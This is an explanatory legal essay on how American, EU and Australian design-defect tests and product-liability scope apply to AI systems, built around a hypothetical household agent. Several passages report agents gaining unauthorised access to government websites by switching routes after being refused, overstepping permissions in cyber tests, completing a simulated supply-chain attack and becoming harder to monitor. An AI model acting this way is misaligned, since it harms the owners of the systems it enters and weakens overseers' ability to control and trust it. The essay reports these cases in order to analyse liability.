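# Design defect tests in product liability and AI systems whose risks rise with capability

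## Design defects, and why an AI system's risk can rise with its capability

Product liability law makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm done by a defective product. If a faulty kettle burns a guest, the guest can claim against the company that made it, even though somebody else bought it. But when a kitchen knife cuts someone's finger or a ladder tips over, the injured person usually bears the loss, because nothing was wrong with the product. Each legal system therefore needs a test that separates defective products from those that are only dangerous.

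That test is hardest to frame for a product's design, because almost any design could be made safer by making the product more expensive or less useful. A car that could not exceed 20 miles an hour would save lives, but few people would buy it. Courts in the United States mostly ask whether the maker passed up a safer design that was worth having. Under European Union and Australian law, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Both approaches developed around products such as bottles, cars and medicines, and courts now have to apply them to AI systems. An AI system here means a trained network (the model) together with the software, tools and safeguards that a company sells around it. A new version can be far more useful than the old one and also able to do far more damage.

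### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own plan. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes in a customer's face because of a hairline fracture in the glass, while the rest of the crate is fine. A design defect is in the plan itself, so every unit made as intended has it. For example, if a kettle is designed with its handle directly above the steam vent, every kettle made to that design scalds its user. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger they would not see for themselves, such as when a drain cleaner's label doesn't mention that the product gives off poisonous gas on contact with bleach.

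Lawyers fight over these labels because the label decides what the injured person has to prove. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law casebook, describes a Texas case in which the label mattered. Tiburicio Ledesma's nearly new Ford pickup lurched out of control and hit two parked cars. Ledesma blamed a rear axle that had come loose, but Ford said the crash had torn it loose. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded about $215,000. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury instructions did not require jurors to find that the truck departed from Ford's specifications. The jurors might have thought only that the axle was badly designed, and in Texas a design claim also requires proof of a safer alternative design.

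### Strict liability and negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, while strict liability does not require proof that the defendant was careless. Under negligence, the customer injured by the exploding bottle would have to find out what went wrong on an assembly line customers never see, and show that a careful company would have prevented it. Under strict liability, the customer has to prove only that the bottle was cracked and that the crack caused the injury, however good the factory's inspections were. Sharkey explains that courts thought this fair partly because the manufacturer is better placed to test its products, and partly because it can insure against the losses or spread them over all its customers through the price.

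For design defects, the line between strict liability and negligence blurs. A court can identify a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in a bottle, by comparing the product with the company's own design. To judge the design itself, the court needs an outside standard, and most American courts chose to weigh the design's dangers against its benefits. That comes close to asking whether the designers took reasonable care, as a negligence test would. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 paper on AI and liability, describes "strict" product liability as having drifted toward negligence for design and warning defects, while liability for manufacturing defects stayed truly strict. The paper favours the truly strict kind as an option for AI.

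European and Australian law apply one standard to every kind of defect and call the liability strict throughout, but the injured person must still prove that the product was defective. How strict the liability is in practice depends on how readily courts find a defect. The manufacturer becomes something like an insurer if judges infer a defect from almost any accident, while the injured person may be no better off than under negligence if a defect is very hard to prove.

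### Why most AI failures are design claims

Software has few manufacturing defects like the cracked bottle, because copying a file is close to perfect. When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) deletes the wrong folder, the user nearly always has the product the developer meant to ship. The problem comes from the choice of training data, the behaviour that training rewarded, or a decision to let the agent delete files without asking, all of which are part of the product's design. Exceptions include a corrupted download or a server that loads the wrong version of a model. A claimant might also argue that a harmful answer departs from the design because the developer intended the model to refuse. That argument has some force, but every copy of the model shares the same weakness, which is usually the sign of a design defect.

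The shift toward design claims began long before AI. Sharkey notes that most cases concerned manufacturing defects when the American rule of strict liability took shape, and that design and warning claims multiplied later, as complex products injured people while working as intended. AI continues the trend, which makes it harder for injured people in the United States to recover, because they lose the easier claim of a manufacturing defect, such as a bottle that explodes. Courts have not settled what counts as "the design". Most of the decisions surveyed in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) looked for a defect in each feature separately, while at least one treated a whole chatbot as the product.

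### Where the tests come from

Modern American law starts with Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), published by the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body whose "restatements" summarise case law and influence courts without binding them. Section 402A made sellers liable for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if they had taken all possible care, and most states adopted it. It used a single formula for every kind of defect. The Restatement (Third) of 1998 superseded it and, as ALI's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* explains, set a separate standard for each of the three kinds; for design, that standard is the reasonable alternative design. In Europe, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) called liability without fault "the sole means of adequately solving the problem" of sharing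 out the risks of modern technology, and defined a defect by the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps that idea and replaces the old text for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Australia's law reform commission, the ALRC (1989), proposed going further than either the American or the European law, by compensating any loss caused by the way goods acted, with no need to prove a defect. The government's economic advisers on the Industry Commission objected to leaving out the defect requirement, and in 1992 Parliament instead enacted the European model as Part VA of the Trade Practices Act. Part 3-5 of the Australian Consumer Law has since replaced those provisions, and Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes it as still largely based on the 1985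 directive.

### How capability can raise risk

Capability here means what an AI system can do if asked or left to act, whether useful or harmful. The definition covers both because the same skill can often be used for either. A system that can find the weak point in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief get in, and the technical work is much the same up to the last step. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed more than 30 models and found rapid gains on both offensive and defensive cyber tasks, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). This is why *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) treats the most advanced general-purpose models as a separate problem from AI built for one risky job, such as screening job applicants.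 The danger of a screening tool comes from how it is used, whereas a general-purpose model can be a threat because of what it can do, whatever its maker intended it for.

An AI system's risk depends on its access as much as its skill. If a chatbot misreads an electricity bill, it gives a wrong answer that its user may notice, but an agent with the user's bank login pays the wrong amount. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the potential harm when an agent errs or exceeds its instructions grows with its access and the stakes of its task. Capability increases this potential harm indirectly, since people don't give a bank login to an agent that cannot use it. Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University quoted in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, warns that an agent's powers tend to grow tool by tool, without anyone asking again whether the original task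 calls for them.

Events in 2026 offer some evidence that an AI system's risk can rise with its capability. Since September, OpenAI has disclosed that its agents gained unauthorised access to Australian and US government websites, among others, and it has told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity. The Indian Express reports that the agent in the Australian case was assigned to compile public figures on medical spending, and that when the website denied it access by one route, it tried another. A less capable agent would probably have stopped at the first refusal.

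AISI measured something similar under controlled conditions when it put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra into simulated computer networks to see whether the model would attack targets outside its assigned task. Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures come from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, which also reports that the behaviour fell substantially once the testers told the model that anything not listed was out of bounds. The rate therefore depends heavily on the instructions the model is given, as well as on the model itself.

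Such results are a poor basis for estimating accident rates among ordinary customers. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had overstepped their authority during cybersecurity tests. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* notes that, according to the public accounts, none of this happened in ordinary commercial use, and the testers had loosened the usual safeguards or permissions. The incidents are good evidence of what capable agents can do with few restrictions, but they don't reliably indicate how often a customer's agent will do the same.

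People also rely more on a system that is usually right. Researchers at Oxford and the organisation SaferAI studied how AI companies oversee agents that write the companies' own code. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that each agent submits its work with an explanation of what it did and why, and that human reviewers tend to accept the explanation. The study relied on the companies' public disclosures and concerns programmers, so it is only indirect evidence about households, but a tired parent seems unlikely to check more carefully than a professional reviewer.

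Users' reliance on a system can outweigh an improvement in its accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that a system errs on one task in 10 and a wary user catches nine out of 10 errors, so one task in 100 ends badly. The next version errs on only one task in 50, but the user has stopped checking, so one task in 50 ends badly. The user now suffers twice as many mistakes, even though the system makes a fifth as many errors.

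Checking AI systems is getting harder for specialists too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### How capability can lower risk

Greater capability can also reduce risk. A more capable system makes fewer simple errors. It is better at interpreting vague instructions, and it may recognise a fraudulent invoice that a weaker system would have paid. Nguyen, who argues for tougher Australian rules, accepts that AI systems are often more accurate than people and that self-driving cars should make roads safer. If a better system replaces a careless human or a worse system, total harm can fall even though the new system sometimes fails.

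Safeguards can improve as well. AISI's first trends report, published in December 2025, compared how long its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Testers could still bypass every system by some method.

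A single model can even raise some risks while lowering others. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct at odds with what its developers intended. Yet Astra did much worse on AISI's attack test. OpenAI also found it harder to monitor than its predecessor, so some misconduct may have gone undetected. Taken at face value, the results suggest that the model behaves better on routine work but worse in one dangerous area. Whether its overall risk is higher or lower depends on how much of its use falls in that area and how serious the resulting harm is.

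Expected harm is the number of tasks times the failure rate times the average loss per failure. Greater capability usually lowers the failure rate but raises the other two, so someone has to show, with evidence about the particular product, that its risk has risen.

### The household agent

A hypothetical product allows a comparison of the legal tests on the same facts. The household agent is software that runs errands for a family, and its maker sells it in successive versions. Version 1 keeps the calendar and drafts messages for its owner to send. Version 2 also pays bills and orders goods by itself. Version 3 also manages the family's savings, bargains with companies, and writes and runs its own programs. For each version, the maker could add one more safeguard, such as a confirmation step before risky actions.

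All the numbers in the table are invented round figures, chosen for easy arithmetic. Each version has one million users, and every amount is in dollars per user per year.

| Version | Value | Expected harm | Harm the added safeguard prevents | Cost of the added safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 200 | 50 | 60 |

"Value" is what the agent is worth before subtracting expected harm, and "expected harm" includes losses to users and to other people. The cost of the safeguard includes lost usefulness as well as engineering. A confirmation step may be easy to program but make the agent much less useful if it interrupts a family 20 times a day or stops the agent from acting while everyone is asleep.

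From Version 1 to Version 3, harm grows a hundredfold and value grows twenty-five-fold, so harm rises from 1% of value to 4%. Each version still leaves people better off overall than the one before, because value minus harm rises from 198 to 980 to 4,800.

These figures are compatible with a falling error rate. If Version 1 handles 1,000 tasks a year for each user and gets one in 1,000 wrong, at an average loss of $2, its expected harm is $2 per user per year. If Version 2 handles 2,000 tasks and gets one in 2,000 wrong, its error rate is half as high. But Version 2 also moves money, and if its average mistake loses $20, its expected harm is $20 per user per year.

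Version 3 adds a different kind of danger. Of its 200 in expected harm, 50 comes from routine accidents, such as a bad investment or a cancelled insurance policy. The other 150 comes from a disaster, say an attack in which criminals turn the agent's programming skill on a country's payment system. The chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, and it would do $150 billion of damage. One thousandth of $150 billion is $150 million, which is $150 for each of the million users. (The 50 that the safeguard prevents comes off the total of 200, and need not be the routine part.)

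This average includes a disaster that does not happen in 999 years out of 1,000. In those years, the accident records show harm of about 50 per user. The chance of ten years of sales without the disaster is about 99%, and throughout that time Version 3 would look four times safer than it is.

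## Which AI systems, makers and harms product liability covers

If a household AI agent pays a family's savings into a stranger's account and the family sues, the court will consider three questions before it reaches the agent's design: whether the agent is a product, whether the defendant can be held responsible for it, and whether product liability covers this kind of loss. European legislation largely settles whether AI is a product, but American courts still disagree.

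### Products and services in American law

The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. A chatbot is intangible, but the same provision lets courts treat intangible things, such as electricity, as products when people buy and use them in much the same way as ordinary goods. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues that product liability should cover social media, explains why it excludes services. A doctor or lawyer usually deals with the customer directly and tailors the work to them, so carelessness is easier to prove than it would be in a distant factory.

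An AI system has some features of a product and some of a service. Millions of subscribers use the same model without ever dealing with the people who built it, just as toaster buyers do. But the model often runs on the company's own computers, and each subscriber gets different answers. If a court calls it a service, an injured person can't rely on strict liability and has to prove negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically treated software as a service, so it is unclear whether strict liability extends to language models.

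The best-known ruling for plaintiffs is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app in which people chat with invented characters, after her son's suicide. The company argued that it provided a service, not a product. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let the case proceed and, according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), accepted that the app was a product because the alleged harms came from alleged design defects. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes this reasoning as covering claims about how a chatbot works but not claims about the ideas it expresses.

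Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open after the ruling. The judge decided only whether the complaint could proceed if its allegations were true, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits. Other courts can adopt the reasoning but don't have to.

Cases in California may produce a fuller answer. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The lawyers' motion described eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh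 Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more cases in October, and that the group expects them to join the rest.

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) takes the coordination of the ChatGPT cases as a sign that lawsuits over AI harms have grown from scattered complaints into mass product litigation. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) is titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but the title does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, because coordination only puts similar cases before one judge. As of early December 2026, no published ruling in the proceeding appears to have decided that question.

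### The social media verdict

The closest precedent for these cases comes from social media. In March 2026, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. As SCOCAblog explains, the court had thrown out the product liability claims before trial, and the jury decided the case on negligence. The court reasoned that product liability doesn't fit platforms because they are intangible and everyone uses them differently.

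Other judges have been more willing to apply product liability to software. In *Neville v. Snap*, a case about teenagers who bought fentanyl through Snapchat, a California court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims continue. The federal judge in charge of the parallel national litigation asked whether each function of a platform resembled something tangible, and declined to classify platforms as a whole. That approach could help people injured by AI agents, because a court that hesitates to call a trained network a product might still accept that a spending limit or a confirmation step works like the guard on a saw.

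SCOCAblog answers the point about differing users with the example of a hammer, which is the same product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture. The comparison works well for infinite scrolling, which is the same for everybody, but less well for a chatbot, because customers pay mostly for its varying output. Still, the training and safeguards behind that output are the same for every user of a given version, and design claims usually attack those.

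On June 9, 2026, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Meta and YouTube a new trial in *K.G.M.* She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content" on the platform (Insurance Journal, 2026). The court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. Both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

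Settlements keep many of the other cases out of the appeal courts. In October, Meta settled with both teenagers in the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only expected defendant (Geo News, *Meta settles with teen during trial testing claims social media caused depression*, 2026). Not all plaintiffs get as far as trial. In November, a California appeal court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims (Curley, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, 2026).

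### The states' suits against OpenAI

State governments have found a way to sue over AI without having to establish that it is a product. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, place the suits under consumer law, and a claim about misleading the public doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. Besides injuries, the complaints cover poor tax advice and "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

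Florida sued earlier, in June. Its case might clarify more about product liability because it includes product-liability and failure-to-warn theories, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

### Section 230 and free speech

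Even if a chatbot is a product, federal law may give its maker a defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online company as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. In August 2026 a federal appeal court held that this is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so social media companies could not use it to appeal before trial (Jones, *US court rules Meta, other tech companies must face thousands of lawsuits*). Section 230 suits a social network better than a chatbot, which generates its own text. A company could argue that the text derives from other people's writing in the training data, but that is hard to sustain when the output is new, according to Mondaq's article on the social media cases. AI companies therefore rely more on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts have not settled whether a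 model's output is speech, and the *Garcia* judge was not prepared to hold that it is at that early stage of the case. If it is speech, a claim about a missing safeguard may still survive, as the claim about Instagram's design did. Both defences look weaker when an AI agent takes an action such as paying the wrong account, because the payment is neither information provided by somebody else nor an expression of opinion.

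### Software in European law

The EU's 2024 directive defines software as a product, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, and its recitals (the explanatory notes at the front) list AI systems as an example. But the directive does not cover services as such, so courts still have to distinguish software supplied online from a service that a company performs using software. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has final authority over how the directive is interpreted, has not yet ruled on that distinction.

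The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) suggests asking who is really using the software. A person who drives their own car is using a product, while a person in a taxi is buying a service from a company that uses one. To decide which of these an online offering resembles, the institute, a non-profit association of lawyers, proposes four criteria:

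- who chose this particular software over other ways of doing the job
- who decides when and how often it runs
- who gives it prompts, commands or other input
- who is the first to check its output

In one of the institute's examples, a lonely person asks a companion chatbot for advice, the chatbot strongly suggests suicide, and the person is severely injured attempting it. The institute classes the chatbot as a product because the lonely person is the one using it. By contrast, when a hospital uses a cancer-detection system and misses a tumour, the system is a product for the purposes of its developer's liability, but the hospital has provided a service.

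The criteria become harder to apply as an agent gets more capable. A family that uses Version 1 of the household agent chooses it, opens it, types the request and reads the draft message. Version 3 may start work at three in the morning, using information it has collected itself, and perhaps nobody checks the result. The family still chose the agent but no longer clearly meets the other criteria. The maker could then argue that it runs a household-management service, especially if the agent works on the maker's servers. The argument would probably fail, because the institute treats a customer-owned self-driving car as a product even though the car does the driving. A comparison with self-driving taxis would help the maker more, because the fleet operator provides a service.

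Information is also outside the directive. In the *Krone* case of 2021, a newspaper's health tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The European Law Institute applies this ruling to a similar recipe on a social media platform that uses AI. Product liability does not apply if the AI merely displays a user's mistaken post, but the platform can be liable as the AI's manufacturer if the AI writes the faulty recipe itself. The platform can also be liable if the AI has wrongly learned to pick the recipe with the longest treatment time from several that other people posted. Under this approach, product liability would apply to most of what a chatbot or agent produces.

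Calling something a service does not always protect its provider from product liability either. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital prepared a kidney for transplant with a defective fluid that another hospital under the same authority had made. The court held that product liability could apply to the fluid even though nobody had sold it. By analogy, a company that builds faulty software and uses it to serve customers could be liable as the software's manufacturer. The institute doubts the analogy holds when software and service are closely interwoven, as on a social media platform.

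The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity. A volunteer who posts an open-source model online is exempt, however capable the model is. A company that sells a household agent built on that model is not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers companies that give models away to attract paying customers, because supply can be commercial without a price if it has an "economic or business character".

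### Software in Australian law

The Australian Consumer Law imposes liability for safety defects only on goods, which it defines to include computer software. In *ACCC v Valve* (2016), the national consumer regulator's case against the company behind the Steam games store, the Federal Court confirmed that downloaded software counts as goods. Other digital material that comes with the software, such as data that does not run as a program, may not count as goods.

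It is still unclear whether many AI systems count as goods. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) found that uncertainty over the line between goods and services is a barrier to applying the law to new technology. Each transaction must be classified as a whole, as one or the other. The Treasury thinks a security camera with online storage would most likely count as goods, but says the answer depends on the facts of each case. A household agent that runs on the maker's servers, with only a small app on the family's phone, is less like the downloaded games in *Valve*. An Australian court could treat it as a service, in which case the safety-defect test would not apply. The Treasury suggested amending the definition of goods to name more digital items.

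### Who counts as the manufacturer

Several companies may help build and sell one agent. One trains the model, another adds tools and a payment system, and a third sells the result under its own brand. American strict liability generally covers the whole commercial chain, including retailers. SCOCAblog cites *Bolger v. Amazon*, in which a California appeal court applied strict liability to every business that helps bring goods to consumers, if doing so serves the doctrine's purposes.

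The EU directive covers developers, companies that put their own name on a product somebody else made, and makers of defective components. A model developer can therefore be liable for a flaw in the model even if another company sells the agent built on it. Importers can also be liable, which matters because many AI companies are based outside the EU.

Australian law defines a manufacturer as someone who "grows, extracts, produces, processes or assembles goods", a definition that was not written for neural networks. The Australian Treasury found that the definition could adapt but recommended making it clearer for software. If the manufacturer has no place of business in Australia, the importer counts as the manufacturer. This works well for physical goods such as kettles, but a family that subscribes directly to an overseas AI agent may have no local importer to sue.

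### Which harms the law compensates

All three regimes cover death and bodily injury, and the victim need not be the customer. This matters for agents, whose mistakes often hurt third parties, and some of the chatbot cases already involve such victims. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits over a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. Her estate is suing in the California proceeding, and in April 2026 a federal judge allowed his estate's case to continue alongside it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a separate suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans.

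For other harms, the answer depends heavily on the country.

| Harm | United States | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or bodily injury | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological harm alone | Varies by state | If medically recognised | Untested; strongest for a recognised psychiatric illness |
| Private property, other than the product itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Property used only for business | Usually | No | Generally no |
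| Destroyed private data | Unsettled | Yes | Doubtful |
| Pure economic loss | Generally no | No | Generally no |

Psychological harm is central to the chatbot cases. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed claims about gambling addiction because the state's law requires a physical injury, as Mondaq's article on generative AI companies notes. EU law covers psychological damage if doctors recognise and certify it, which leaves out ordinary anxiety or distress. Meta's lawyers contested the diagnosis itself, arguing that claims about social media addiction must fail because the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses doesn't list it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is social media addiction real?* (2026). The same objection would apply to dependence on chatbots, but not to depression that resulted from it.

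In Australia, the statutory definition of personal injury excludes mental conditions short of a recognised psychiatric illness. The Treasury mentions an argument that courts could read the safety-defect provisions more broadly, but nobody has yet brought a psychological injury claim under them.

Of the three, only the EU lists data as a separate kind of loss. Its directive covers only the destruction or corruption of data, so a family can claim if an agent deletes their photographs but not if it sends them to a stranger. In Australia, even the claim for deleted photographs is uncertain because of the doubt in *Valve* about whether mere data are goods.

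Pure economic loss is money lost without an injury to anyone or damage to their property. The European Law Institute gives the example of flawed investment software that shrinks its user's savings. This exclusion is serious for the household agent because much of the work Versions 2 and 3 do is handling money.

Product liability can exclude much of the harm from a cyberattack on a business. Suppose criminals use Version 3 to break into a bakery company's network. They lock the tills for a week, wipe the customer records and overheat an industrial oven, which burns an employee. All three regimes cover this kind of injury. In the United States, the company could claim for the oven, and possibly for sales lost because the oven was out of action. It probably could not claim for sales lost because the tills were locked, and whether it could claim for the wiped records is open to dispute. Under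 the EU directive, the company would get nothing, because only natural persons can claim. It would probably get nothing in Australia either, because the property rules there protect household goods and private buildings. If the criminals had instead shut down a hospital's ventilators and killed patients, the deaths would be within the scope of all three regimes.

Contract law and ordinary negligence may fill some of these gaps, but third parties have no contract with the maker, and negligence law also restricts claims for pure economic loss.

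These exclusions can also remove a maker's reason to add safeguards. Most of Version 3's expected harm is pure economic loss. Its routine accidents include bad investments, and an attack on a payment system would cost many people money but physically hurt few. Version 2 has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its added safeguard is worth having because it costs $8 and prevents $10 of harm. But if product liability covered only half of that harm, the maker would spend $8 to avoid at most $5 in compensation. It would need some other reason to add the safeguard, such as regulation or fear of losing customers.

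## The American reasonable-alternative-design test, step by step

Once a court accepts that an AI agent is a product and that product liability covers the loss, an injured person in most American states has to show what the maker should have built instead. This requirement comes from Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks of harm and leaving out that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe".

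Suppose a family's Version 2 household agent mistakes a renewal notice from the heating company for a scam and cancels the contract. The family is away, the house freezes, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins the furniture. The family sues, arguing that the agent should have asked before cancelling anything.

### What the injured person must show

The family must first show that the risk was foreseeable. It is enough that an agent with the power to cancel contracts will sometimes cancel the wrong one, and that losing an essential service can cause a household damage. Nobody had to predict the burst pipe itself. But Twerski and Henderson report in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that most American courts do not hold a seller responsible for information unavailable at the time of sale. These two law professors drafted the Restatement (Third), so they know the test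 well but are also defending their own work.

Next, the family needs a specific alternative that would have worked. In *Dancy v. Hyster* (1997), a lift truck overturned onto its driver's foot, and the driver lost the leg below the knee. The driver's expert proposed a mesh guard around the operator's compartment. A federal appeals court ruled for the manufacturer because there was no reliable evidence that the guard would survive a fall, or that it would not break and stab the operator. Plaintiffs do better when the alternative already exists. In a 1999 Rhode Island case, a worker's arm went into a conveyor belt. The company that made the conveyor's pulley was already making a version with extra steel around it for other customers, and the state's supreme court thought a jury should decide whether that was a reasonable alternative.

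The alternative must also make the product safer overall, not only in the accident that happened. James Mikolajczyk died of head injuries after a driver hit his Ford Escort from behind at high speed and his seat collapsed backwards. A stiffer seat might have saved him, but Ford's side argued that a seat that gives way protects people better in other kinds of collision. In 2008 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial court had not instructed jurors to weigh the seat's risks against its benefits. The maker of the household agent could similarly argue that a confirmation step would have saved this family's heating but would make other families miss urgent payments.

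Finally, leaving out the alternative must make the product "not reasonably safe", which requires judging whether the maker should have adopted it. A customer burned by coffee served at 180 to 190 degrees Fahrenheit sued the restaurant chain Hardee's. Although cooler coffee was obviously possible, a federal appeals court in 2001 upheld a verdict for the chain and the exclusion of the customer's expert, who had not compared the safety gained by serving cooler coffee with the pleasure lost.

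### Comment f and the burden of proof

The Restatement's official commentary explains how to judge an alternative. Its comment f lists factors that a court may consider, including:

- how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm is
- the instructions and warnings that come with the product
- what consumers expect of the product, including expectations that marketing creates
- the alternative's effect on production costs
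- its effect on the product's lifespan, maintenance, repair and appearance
- the range of products left for consumers to choose from

Several of these factors can favour either side. If the household agent's maker advertises that families can forget about their bills, few families will check what the agent does, so a mistake is more likely to cause damage. Twerski and Henderson note more generally that consumers' perception of a product affects how they use it and therefore how likely it is to hurt someone. But consumer expectations are only one factor. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that the Restatement (Third) no longer treats them as an independent standard for judging a design. The maker could rely on consumer choice, since some families want an agent that never interrupts them.

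The injured person must prove both that the alternative was reasonable and that it would have reduced the harm. Comment f makes this somewhat easier. The injured person does not need an expert when the better design is obvious, as with a stuffed toy whose hard buttons come off and could choke a small child. They also do not have to set out every cost and benefit "with particularity", because much of the relevant data is hard for an outsider to get. This matters for AI systems because the maker, unlike the family, knows how often users ignore or resent a confirmation message.

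States divide the burden of proof differently. In Arkansas, the injured person has to show that a safer design would work, but the manufacturer can then defeat the claim by showing that the safer design would cost too much. California goes further in the injured person's favour. Its standard jury instruction, quoted in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the manufacturer prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks.

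Henderson and Twerski say in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* that plaintiffs must show a reasonable alternative in most but not all design cases. The main exception is a product that fails to do its basic job. If the wings fall off a new aircraft in normal flight, a jury may infer a defect without evidence of a better design.

### The balancing rule as a formula

David Owen, an American scholar of product liability, defines the risk-utility test as whether the safety benefits of designing away a foreseeable danger exceed the resulting costs (Owen (2008), in *Design defects*). Written as a formula, a design is defective if

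**H > C + U + N**

where

- H is the expected harm that the alternative would prevent
- C is the extra money it would cost
- U is the usefulness it would take away
- N is the expected harm from any new dangers it would create

The deciding term was U in the coffee case and N in the car seat case. Section 2(b) contains no equation, and a jury will rarely have a reliable figure for every term, but the formula still helps show what each piece of evidence contributes.

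The test closely resembles a famous formula for negligence. The American judge Learned Hand set out the formula in 1947, when deciding whether a barge's owner was partly to blame after the barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with nobody on board to raise the alarm. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, states it as B < P × L, meaning that a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of injury (P) times the size of the loss (L). If a machine has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 injury, the expected harm is $50. A guard that removes the danger is worth adding at $30 but not at $80.

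Few precautions remove a danger completely. If the guard only halves the chance of injury, it prevents $25 of expected harm, and even $30 is too much to pay for it. H in the design formula is this reduction in expected harm, and C, U and N together make up Hand's burden. Twerski and Henderson say they set out to put the essence of Hand's formula into plain words.

Some people find this kind of calculation repugnant when lives are at stake. White's *Risk-Utility Analysis and the Learned Hand Formula* opens with a court condemning Ford's conduct as callous in the case of the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end crashes. The court said there was evidence that Ford could have fixed the design at minimal cost but delayed after "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". A court may therefore judge a design by a cost-benefit comparison, and a jury may punish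 the manufacturer for having made one. The Pinto ruling is easier to reconcile with the formula if the repair really was cheap, because the design would then have failed the comparison too.

### Weighing one design change or the whole product

A court could apply the risk-utility test to a single design change or to the entire product, and the results can differ. A car is worth far more to its owner than the expected cost of its crashes. If the court applied the test to the whole car, the car would pass even if the manufacturer left out a $10 shield that prevents $100 of expected fire damage.

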